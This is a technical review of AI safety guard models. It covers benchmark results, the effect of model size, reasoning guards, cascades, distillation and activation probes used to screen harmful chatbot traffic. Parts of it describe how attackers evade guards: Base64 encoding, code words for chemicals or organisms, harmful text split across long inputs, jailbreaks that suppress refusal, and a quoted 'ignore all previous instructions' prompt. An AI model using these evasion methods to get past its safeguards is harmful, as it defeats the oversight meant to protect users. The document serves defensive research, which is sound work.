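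A useful record would give the guard's exact version and mode, its detection rate in each category with a margin of error, its false-positive rate, and the date of the test. The mode matters because Qwen3Guard 8B's detection rate on inputs drops from 94.9% to 82.3% in loose mode. The date matters because hosted systems change. GPT-5.2's detection rate on harmful inputs was 4.3 percentage points lower than in a run about six months earlier, under the same version number, and Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on inputs rose from 16.0% to 20.3% over the same period. The code calls for providers to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. Waibl and colleagues, who produced the benchmark, have published software that runs about 30 guards through a single interface, which makes it fairly easy to repeat a test.

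The record would also have to list what the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark has no multi-turn conversations, agents or real traffic, and nearly all of its content moderation prompts are short and in English. A one-sentence phishing request is also very different from the large-scale attacks that make cyber offence a systemic risk. A deployer can fill some of these gaps by running the same software on a labelled sample of its own messages, which would also show how much of its traffic is harmful.

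## Whether a larger guard model detects more

A 3B general model did about as well as an 8B guard in BELLS-O, so size is not the only factor. Two other benchmarks from 2026 address size directly and seem to contradict each other. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, compared 14 open guards and concluded that larger is not safer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards and concluded that larger models within a family consistently detect better.

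### Fourteen guards from different developers

Harsh and colleagues tested guards ranging from 110 million to about 20 billion parameters on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. About 55% of the texts count as unsafe. They rank the guards by detection rate because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The false-positive rates in this table are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

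| Guard | Parameters | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4B | 84.0% | 46% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77.3% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4B | 46.8% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
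| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21B | 24.9% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first partly because it flags about two-thirds of all the texts, including nearly half of the safe ones. If its "controversial" label is counted as safe instead, the same model falls to tenth. When the guards are ranked by the average of their detection rate and the share of safe texts they let through, NVIDIA's 8B guard comes first, at 73%, and Qwen3Guard comes seventh, at 69%.

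Some of the result still holds after this correction. Qwen3Guard in its looser setting and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both wrongly flag about 7% of safe texts, but Qwen3Guard detects nearly twice as many unsafe ones. On these labels, the 4B guard separates safe from unsafe texts better than a guard with five times as many parameters.

The general claim about size has weaker support. Harsh and colleagues report a positive correlation between size and detection, +0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, although they call it an "inverse correlation". With only 14 guards, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are consistent with either a moderate benefit from size or none. One of the sizes may also be wrong, since the paper lists DynaGuard as 8B in its results and as 4B in its appendix.

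### The same guard at several sizes

TRACE contains 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a dataset that covers nine risk categories and ten attack strategies, and the safe ones from real conversations. Wu's team had four reasoning models respond to each prompt and kept both the answer and the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers. Three large models then labelled every prompt, trace and answer by majority vote. The table gives F1 scores for the five model families that Wu's team tested at more than one size.

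| Family | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 48.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
| | 8B | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 49.4% | 53.9% | 50.4% |
| | 9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85.5% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| | 4B | 88.3% | 72.0% | 83.1% |
| | 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B | 83.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
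| | 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B | 88.2% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| | 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

The larger model does better in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. On prompts, YuFeng-XGuard gains nothing measurable from 13 times as many parameters, and Qwen3Guard gains three points, nearly all of which the 4B model already achieves. The gains on reasoning traces are mostly larger, up to 17 points for PolyGuard. A trace can contain a long discussion of a harmful method and then a rejection of it, so judging a trace probably takes more reading ability than judging a one-line request.

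ShieldGemma's gains deserve less weight than the others. About 45% of the final answers are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 62%, and both ShieldGemma models score below that. Wu and colleagues found that these models flag far too much safe content. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the 2B version instead missed more than half of the unsafe texts, though it had the highest precision of all 14 guards.

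Google's 27B version doesn't clearly extend the trend either. Zaratiana and colleagues compared it with six other guards, and it came last on both prompts (69.6%) and responses (66.5%). It did well on OpenAI's moderation dataset (80.5%) but scored only 57.3% on HarmBench's prompts, perhaps because it covers few harm types and misses much of what HarmBench counts as harmful. TRACE didn't include this version, so the results for the three sizes don't come from a single comparison.

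TRACE also has a subset of prompts that attackers have encoded, for instance in Base64, and on these the smaller model sometimes scores higher. The 1B Llama Guard 3 scored 33.1% on the final answers and the 8B version 2.9%. This is poor evidence that smaller guards are better at decoding, because a guard can score fairly well on this subset by flagging whatever it can't decode. The two ShieldGemma models have identical scores on every part of the subset, probably because both flagged everything in it.

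### Why both findings can hold

Across all 18 guards in TRACE, the correlation between size (on a logarithmic scale) and F1 on prompts is only about 0.05, even weaker than in the ICLR paper. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats the 12B Llama Guard 4 by 19 points, while the largest Qwen3Guard beats the smallest by three. If a study includes only one guard from each developer, the large differences between developers hide the smaller differences due to size.

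Guards from different developers differ in their training data, their underlying model, how readily they flag, and the policy they apply. Training data alone can matter more than size. YuFeng-XGuard 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B both start from Qwen3 8B, but YuFeng-XGuard trained on 2.8 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. YuFeng-XGuard leads by 8.5 points on reasoning traces, and its 0.6B version slightly outscores the 8B Qwen3Guard. Wu and colleagues caution that data quality or training details could also explain the lead. Several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, so its definition of harm may be unusually close to the benchmark's.

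The choice of policy can have a similar effect. *Shieldstral* reports that ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 52.0% on English prompts from two multilingual benchmarks. In Mistral's test of adaptability, where each question named a specific kind of harm, the same model scored 87.4% on physical harm and 97.2% on cybercrime. The tests differ in other ways, but no size comparison in TRACE shows a gap nearly this large.

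Wu and colleagues also argue that the underlying model matters, because guards built on Qwen models generally beat guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. That comparison has the same weakness as the ICLR paper's, since Qwen-based guards also tend to have newer and larger training sets. One of the three labellers was also a Qwen model, which might slightly favour Qwen-based guards. Which model wrote the traces doesn't seem to matter much, since Qwen3Guard 8B scored about the same on traces from Qwen and Gemma models.

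Comparisons within a family are better evidence about size because they hold most of these factors fixed, but some differences remain. Meta built the 1B and 8B Llama Guard 3 on different releases of Llama, and two sizes of a guard can differ in how readily they flag content. Size also doesn't make up for missing training data, as the three Qwen3Guard models showed when they scored nearly the same on agent tasks.

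### The disputed rank of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b

OpenAI's smaller policy-adaptive guard ranks 13th of 14 in one paper and level with the best in another, although both papers tested the same weights.

| Test | Data | Policy and settings | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 English texts, mostly toxic or harmless web text | A policy for each of eight harm categories | Detection rate | 24.9%, 13th of 14 |
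| *Shieldstral* | 13 text benchmarks, several of them about chatbots | Reasoning effort set to high | Average F1 | 84.9%, joint first with Shieldstral |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts, traces and answers in TRACE | Categories based on S-Eval's nine | F1 | 79.6–87.0%, between 4th and 8th of 18 |

The choice of measure doesn't explain the low rank. Ranked by F1 instead, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would still be 13th in the ICLR paper, with 38.0%.

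The data explains more, because nearly three-quarters of the unsafe texts in that benchmark come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. The benchmark counts one of these texts as unsafe if any of seven toxicity scores from Perspective API exceeds 0.5, so a crude insult can count as unsafe even though it asks for nothing dangerous. Each score is also an average over a prompt and its continuation, but the paper says it evaluates only prompts, so a guard may not have seen all the text behind a label. The model flagged 20% of the unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts, but 81% of the prompts from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

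Doubtful labels can't fully explain the result, however. Harsh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 0.7, which leaves only the most toxic texts in the unsafe group, and their figures imply that the model still missed about 73% of them. It also caught 36% of the unsafe items in BeaverTails, which people labelled, while the five guards with the best overall detection caught 86% to 95%. Mistral's benchmarks also include toxic prompts from a multilingual set called RTP-LX. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 87.7% on English prompts from that set and one other.

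The policy is therefore the most likely explanation. A policy-adaptive guard should answer "safe" if it gets a rule about violence and a text full of swearing, so the result depends on which rule accompanied each text and how broadly that rule defined the harm. The model flagged only 8.6% of the texts in the profanity category, which would be very strange if it had been given a clear rule against profanity. Alternatively, the software may have misread the model's answers. Running the same texts again with one policy that covers all eight categories would test whether the policy was the cause.

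In BELLS-O, the model detected 89% of harmful inputs with no false alarms, which agrees with the more favourable results. An operator can reasonably treat the model as a good guard for chatbot traffic, but it needs a carefully tested policy, especially for rude or profane language.

### A guard with 0.3 billion parameters

GLiGuard, the 0.3B guard from Zaratiana and colleagues, averages an F1 of 87.7% on five prompt benchmarks, while the best of the six larger guards, the Qwen-based PolyGuard, averages 89.4%. On four response benchmarks, GLiGuard averages 82.7% and the best guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, averages 84.1%.

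Most guards are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, running the network again for each one. GLiGuard is an encoder, which generates no text and processes the whole input in a single run, where every token can use information from every other token.

The input starts with a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", with a special marker before each label. The message follows. After the single run, the network has a vector (a list of numbers) at each marker, which reflects both the label and the message. A small two-layer network converts each vector into one raw score, $s$. For the safe/unsafe task, the scores become probabilities that sum to 1, as with Shieldstral's "yes" and "no". The harm categories can overlap, so each gets its own probability:

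$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A category applies if $p$ is at least 0.5. Adding a category lengthens the input by a few tokens and requires one more small calculation, so the model can score 14 categories almost as quickly as one. A guard like Shieldstral would need a separate run for each category.

GLiGuard's averages somewhat overstate its performance. Its final verdict is "unsafe" if either the safe/unsafe task or any harm category indicates harm. Zaratiana and colleagues chose this rule because it gave the best average on the benchmarks they report. Without it, the prompt average is 87.0%. The response average depends heavily on one dataset, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5% and no other guard exceeded 70.5%. On the other three response sets, GLiGuard averages about 82%, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard 8B average over 88%.

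Its errors are also typical of a model that reacts to individual words. It flagged "Like a gun?" and a harmless marketing request that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. It missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. But some apparent errors come from the benchmarks, one of which labels a request to find a hit man as safe.

### What another billion parameters costs

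At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model's weights need 2 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters. GLiGuard's weights take about 0.6 GB, an 8B guard's take 16 GB and a 27B guard's take 54 GB. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces these figures in proportion. Each model also needs some working memory.

Zaratiana and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They measured delay with one message at a time and throughput with 256-token messages.

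| Guard | Delay, 64 tokens | Delay, 1,024 tokens | Messages per second, one at a time | Messages per second, 16 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms | 34 | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 421 ms | 454 ms | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 2.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The largest decoder has the shortest delay of the three because it outputs only "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard generates a structured verdict of several tokens. Output length can therefore affect delay more than model size does. The 4B and 8B models take almost the same time, presumably because the fixed software overhead for each token takes longer than the arithmetic.

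A larger guard model takes longer both to process input and to generate output. Going from 64 to 1,024 input tokens adds 229 ms for ShieldGemma 27B, or between 8 and 9 ms per billion parameters. Each token takes longer to generate than to process as input, because the GPU has to fetch all the weights from its memory for every new token. An A100 can fetch roughly 2,000 GB per second, so every billion parameters adds at least 1 ms per generated token. An 8B guard would therefore take at least 0.8 seconds to generate a hundred tokens of reasoning. For a model like gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, only the weights active for each token add to this delay.

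Processing messages in batches lets the GPU use each fetched weight many times, which raises throughput until the GPU's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. ShieldGemma 27B seems close to that limit, since it handles 17.2 messages per second in batches of four and only 19.6 in batches of 16. At the limit, a guard with twice the parameters handles about half as many messages per second on the same hardware. GLiGuard's throughput was still rising at batches of 16, so larger batches would probably increase its lead.

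However, the paper's headline claim of up to 16 times the throughput of Qwen3Guard 8B depends on the software. Waibl and colleagues got about 97 messages per second from that model on a cheaper GPU, with batches of 512. The 4B model also gained nothing from batching while the 8B model gained a lot, which looks like a technical fault. For single messages, a second project also found encoders faster. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a different family of small encoders, also called GLiGuard, and reports 19 ms per request for one of them, compared with 744 ms for WildGuard.

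### Spending the computation on reasoning

A developer can also use more computation without adding parameters, by training a guard to write out its reasoning before the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether this helps by training the same models once on explanations and verdicts and once on verdicts alone, changing as little else as possible. The training data came from GuardReasoner, an existing guard that reasons before its verdict, and has 127,465 examples, each with a written explanation and a verdict. The scores are average F1 over prompt harm, response harm and refusal detection.

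| Model | Parameters | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24B | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| T5-base | 0.22B | 73.0% | 80.0% |
| LeanGuard, a ModernBERT encoder | 0.395B | – | 82.9% |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model. It made the older T5 model worse, but Na attributes this partly to how such models generate text and doesn't treat it as the main evidence. The finished GuardReasoner models scored 82.1% at 1B and 82.5% at 3B, a gain of 0.4 points for nearly triple the size. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 1.24B or 3B, but the controlled comparison covers only the 1.24B model.

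According to Na, the guard's verdict is already set by the time it writes its reasons. When Na regenerated the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. But the guard would also be consistent if sound reasoning led it to the same answer each time. A linear probe supports Na's explanation better, because the model's internal signal for "harmful" was about as strong early in the reasoning as at the verdict. The direct comparison in the table is the best evidence that the reasoning adds nothing on these benchmarks.

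Na estimates the cost of reasoning as

$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1) \times \frac{\text{parameters of reasoning guard}}{\text{parameters of encoder}}$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens. With $T = 100$, this gives a ratio of about 317, which Na describes more cautiously as roughly 100. But the formula assumes that the model processes the whole message again for every token it writes, and most software avoids this by storing earlier results. For a 256-token message and 100 tokens of reasoning, the decoder then processes 356 tokens where the encoder processes 256, so the ratio for arithmetic is only about 4.4. The delay is the larger cost, because the decoder still has to write its 100 tokens one after another.

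The two kinds of guard differ most when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard detected 44.8% of harmful ones and GuardReasoner 1B detected 10.1%. Once a guard has written an argument that a message is harmful, it assigns that verdict a probability close to 1, even if the message was borderline. Its scores therefore bunch at the extremes, and a threshold can't separate clear cases from doubtful ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, both guards would raise 99 false alarms, but LeanGuard would catch about 45 harmful messages and GuardReasoner about 10.

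Na also claims that a heavier reasoning guard is no more robust to errors in its training labels, but the evidence is incomplete. LeanGuard still scored 80.6% after Na reversed 30% of its training labels, but Na compared it only with a T5 model trained without reasoning, not with a reasoning guard trained on the same faulty labels. LeanGuard needs only the first 512 tokens to match GuardReasoner 1B, because the benchmark texts are mostly short or reveal the harm early. An attacker could put the harmful part later, so an operator would have to check long messages in pieces.

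Written reasons have other uses, such as showing a moderator why a guard blocked something, and Na suggests generating them only on request. Na also expects reasoning to improve accuracy when a policy takes several steps to apply. Li and colleagues' deleted-rule test gives this some support, since Qwen3 4B did better with reasoning than without.

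## Using small and large models together

A slow or expensive guard is more practical if it only checks a small part of the traffic. In a cascade, a small model therefore checks every message and passes the doubtful ones to a large model. An operator can also use a large model to train a small one (distillation), or add a probe, which reads activations that the main model computes anyway.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

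Suppose a cascade flags a message only if both of its models flag it. If the small model has a detection rate of $r_1$, the large model has one of $r_2$, and their errors are independent, the cascade's detection rate is

$$r = r_1 \times r_2$$

The average cost per message is

$$c = c_1 + q \times c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of running each model on one message, and $q$ is the share of messages that the small model passes on.

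In a hypothetical set of one million messages, 10,000 (1%) are harmful. If the small model has a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it passes on 9,800 harmful messages and 99,000 harmless ones, or 108,800 in total. If the large model has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 9,310 of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones.

The accuracy figures are invented, but the prices come from Waibl and colleagues, who measured $0.011 per 1,000 outputs for Qwen3Guard 8B in batches and $0.95 for GPT-5.2.

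| | Cascade | Large model on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the large model checks | 108,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 90% | 49% |
| Cost | $114 | $950 |

The cascade costs about an eighth as much and misses 190 more harmful messages. The small model accounts for only $11 of the cascade's cost. About $94 goes on harmless messages that the small model passes to the large one, so halving the small model's false-positive rate would save about $47.

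The tenfold drop in false alarms is less certain than the saving, because it depends on the two models' errors being independent. Both models may wrongly flag the same harmless messages, such as a question about killing a Python process. In the worst case, all 9,900 of the large model's false alarms are among the messages it receives, and the cascade's precision is no better than the large model's. Overlapping errors affect detection much less. With these rates, detection must be between 93% and 95%, and it is highest when both models miss the same messages.

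A cascade is also pointless if the large model doesn't improve on the small model's results. Qwen3Guard 8B and GPT-5.2 detected about equally many plainly worded harmful outputs, so an operator who expects only such messages could use the small guard alone. The large model is more useful for disguised requests or rules with exceptions, provided the small model passes those cases on.

### Harm that never reaches the large model

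Suppose that 1,000 of the million messages contain a new kind of harm, and that the small model detects only 30% of them, which is close to Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the new prompts in Young's test. The large model receives those 300 messages and catches 285, so the cascade's detection rate is 28.5%. The large model would have caught 950 if it had checked every message. Even a perfect large model couldn't raise the cascade's detection rate above 30%.

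Lowering the small model's threshold helps only if the model scores messages containing the new harm at least slightly higher than ordinary ones. If it scores them about the same, the operator would have to send nearly all traffic to the large model to catch the harmful messages.

One remedy is to send the large model a random sample of the messages that the small model let through. A 1% sample would contain about 8,900 messages and cost about $8.50. It would include only about 7 of the 700 missed messages, so it would hardly improve detection. Its purpose is to alert the operator to these misses so that they can collect examples and retrain the small model.

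The large model would also flag about 90 harmless messages in the sample, so a person would still have to look through the flagged messages to notice the seven that have something in common. If only 100 messages contained the new harm, the sample would include none of the 70 missed ones about half the time. Sampling also can't reveal a harm that neither model recognises unless people read some of the unflagged messages.

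A cascade can also use a separate router to decide which inputs go to the larger guard. Lee, Lee and colleagues propose this in *SafeRoute*, where they observe that small distilled guards often fail on "hard" examples that a larger guard gets right. The router picks out those examples, which should help when the small guard is confident but wrong. But the router also learns from known examples, so it might miss a new kind of harm for the same reason the small guard does.

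### Screening by topic

OpenAI uses a cascade for domains such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high detection rates first pick out content in the domain. Safety Reasoner, the company's internal policy-adaptive guard, then checks that content against a detailed taxonomy.

The first stage therefore looks for a topic instead of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, quotes OpenAI's description of a first tier that determines only "whether or not the content is related to biology". A topic filter should miss fewer harmful requests within its domain than a harm filter would, because a request to misuse biology in a new way is still about biology. However, it also sends students' biology homework to the next stage. It can still miss a request if the user disguises the topic, for instance by replacing the name of every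 organism with a code word.

OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, so the user gets an answer without waiting for the verdict and the company can intervene later if the answer is unsafe. This suits harms that build up over a conversation better than a single answer that is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and more checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, so the second stage can use a lot of compute even when a company screens its traffic first.

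Smaller platforms have the same problem. In May 2026, ROOST, a non-profit that distributes open safety tools, noted that running a high-quality classifier on every item has historically been slow or expensive, and recommended pairing such models with faster classifiers. On 6 October 2026, it published a guide to doing this with Musubi, a company that makes moderation models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) lists the guide's four criteria for choosing a model: accuracy on the operator's own policy, cost at the operator's scale, speed, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. The second half of the guide covers thresholds, escalation from small models to large ones, and cases where a single model is better.

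According to their announcement, residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because its profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. A cascade can correct this kind of mistake, since the second model would recognize the word as a place name, but not the opposite kind, where the filter misses harmful text and so never passes it to the second model.

PolicyLM, a new 1.7B-parameter model from Musubi, might make the first stage easier to update. It reads the operator's written policy and scores several categories in one pass, quickly enough for live chat. An operator could add a rule against a new harm the day someone notices it. But AdaGuard 0.6B failed on unfamiliar policies, so an operator should test any small policy-adaptive guard on new rules before relying on it as a filter.

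### Training a small guard with a large model

With distillation, the large model runs during training instead of during use. In the simplest form, the large model labels existing messages and the small model learns from the labels. The large model can also write the messages, as language models did for Qwen3Guard.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this for CBRN weapons:

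1. The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without training to refuse wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. A second, prompted model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. Language models translated and paraphrased the examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and invented new attacks.
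5. The team fine-tuned one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on the results, together with ordinary harmless text.

The team can change the policy by editing the constitution and generating new data. This takes longer than rewriting the prompt of a policy-adaptive guard, but requires much less human labour than labelling thousands of new examples.

Anthropic fine-tuned the first version of the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain. After an estimated 4,700 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the classifiers also blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a usable product.

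The next version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, better thresholds and many more examples of permitted content. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It raised computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million conversations, most of them presumably false alarms.

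Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted guard, with and without written reasoning, and with 32 examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of these, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less. This is good evidence that a smaller fine-tuned model can beat a larger prompted one in a narrow, well-defined domain. However, Anthropic ran the test itself and chose the classifiers' thresholds using its own set of jailbreaks. Among the fine-tuned models, larger classifiers were still consistently more robust when the team trained five sizes on the same amount of data.

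### What the student learns wrongly

A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher labels defensive security advice as harmful, the student probably will too. Anything missing from the constitution will also be missing from the training data.

A less obvious risk is that the student learns the stylistic traces that Waibl and colleagues suspect models leave in their writing. This could happen if a language model wrote every harmful example and people wrote many of the harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues reduce this risk by having the same model write harmless examples too. Their red-teaming also helps rule it out, because people wrote the attack prompts.

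These mistakes matter more if the student screens messages for its own teacher. Both models would tend to flag the same harmless messages, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than the cascade formula predicts. They would also tend to miss the same harms, so sending a random sample to the teacher would not reveal them.

A benchmark may not show how much performance a student model has lost. Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1* compares a 0.6B guard with NVIDIA's 8B Nemotron guard. The small model reached 99.5% of the larger one's score on a public benchmark, but only 91.1% on data from real use. It cost about a third as much to run.

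Prem's results for each training step show the same difference. The score is macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label.

| Version of MiniGuard | Benchmark score | Score on real data, relative to Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 85.0 | – |
| Trained on a teacher's written reasoning as well | 88.6 | 85.6% |
| With 1,200 examples of misleading words added | 89.3 | 87.2% |
| Average of the three best checkpoints | 89.2 | 92.3% |
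| Weights stored at 8-bit precision | 89.3 | 91.1% |

Averaging the weights of three checkpoints (saved versions from one training run) made no difference on the benchmark but raised the score on real data by five points. The 1,200 examples contrasted harmless uses of words such as "shoot", as in "photo shoot", with their use in threats. The teacher's reasoning improved MiniGuard without slowing it down, because MiniGuard doesn't write out its reasoning in use.

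The figures come from the vendor, which describes the teacher inconsistently. The main text lists Nemotron as the teacher, but according to the appendix, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b wrote the reasoning. If the appendix is right, the 91.1% figure compares MiniGuard with a rival model and doesn't measure how much of the teacher's ability MiniGuard kept.

### A probe on the main model's activations

A small guard normally has to process each message itself. A probe avoids most of that work by using vectors the main model has already computed. While processing a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token at each layer. The last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt, so it may contain information about whether the request is harmful.

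*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) took this vector from the final layer and trained a small network to classify it. The network's six layers reduce the 4,096 numbers to two, one for harmful and one for harmless. The paper gives the network's size as 12.6M parameters, about 0.16% of the main model, but the layer sizes it lists add up to nearly 14M.

| Guard | Parameters | BeaverTails, F1 | Aegis 2.0, F1 |
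|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues' probe | 12.6M | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8B | 71.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | – | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 86.1% | – |

The probe ran in under a millisecond, while the main model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its answer. The probe scored 99.1% on WildJailbreak, but was tested only on the dataset's plainly worded prompts, so this result doesn't show how well it handles jailbreaks.

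The comparison gives the probe an advantage because it was trained on examples from the same datasets as the test, while the other scores come from earlier papers about guards with their own training data. The probe's scores probably overstate how well it would do on real traffic, since probes that were almost perfect on familiar datasets did far worse on new ones in Fomin's and Wang's experiments. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports that probes outperformed GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and some smaller guard models in preliminary tests.

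A probe can sometimes detect a jailbreak that has already worked on the main model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

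To test whether harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Models normally answer no. They tended to answer yes when the researchers shifted their activations in the "harmful" direction, but usually still answered no when the shift was in the "refusal" direction. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A guard built on the harmfulness signal did as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better across several jailbreak methods.

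Unlike a probe, a separate guard works without access to the main model's activations, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't normally provide. An operator who replaces the main model can also keep the same guard, but would have to train a new probe because the new model's activations will have different meanings.

### Cascades that start with a probe

A probe costs so little that it can serve as the first stage of a cascade on every message. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first work to combine probes with fine-tuned or prompted language models in this way. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed the idea at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds:

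$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } p(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the large model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } p(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's score for prompt $x$. The probe classifies prompts with high or low scores, and the large model classifies the rest.

A cascade can detect more than its large model does alone because of the upper threshold. In the earlier example, the first stage passed 9,800 harmful messages to the large model. Suppose that 5,000 of them score above the upper threshold. The cascade flags all of these, and the large model catches 95% of the other 4,800. The total is 9,560, compared with 9,500 for the large model alone. However, a harmless message above the upper threshold gets no second check, and the cascade still misses harmful messages below the lower threshold.

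One such cascade, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the large model, made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so the cost formula implies that only about 2% of prompts went to Flash. The result is stronger evidence of a saving than of better accuracy, because the margins of error were wide and the error measure gave most weight to false alarms.

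Long inputs caused particular trouble because a simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long document may barely change the result. If 50 tokens score 4 and the other 9,950 score −1, the average is about −0.98, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues' "MultiMax" probes use the highest score instead, which here is 4. Training on long documents would also have helped, but it raised training costs more than tenfold. The new probes still had difficulty with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and they didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nevertheless uses probes informed by this work in Gemini.

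### Anthropic's second generation

Anthropic's newer classifiers combine distillation, probes and a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues began with weaknesses in the first generation. Attackers had hidden questions in pieces across a long computer program, or told the main model to use innocent words for chemicals, so that the output classifier received only a recipe with "food flavourings". Such tricks also make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under another. To catch these attacks, the team replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates the answer together with the question.

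That made the guard need more compute, so the team put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it, and later replaced that classifier with a probe. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| System | Compute, first generation = 100 | Vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
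| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

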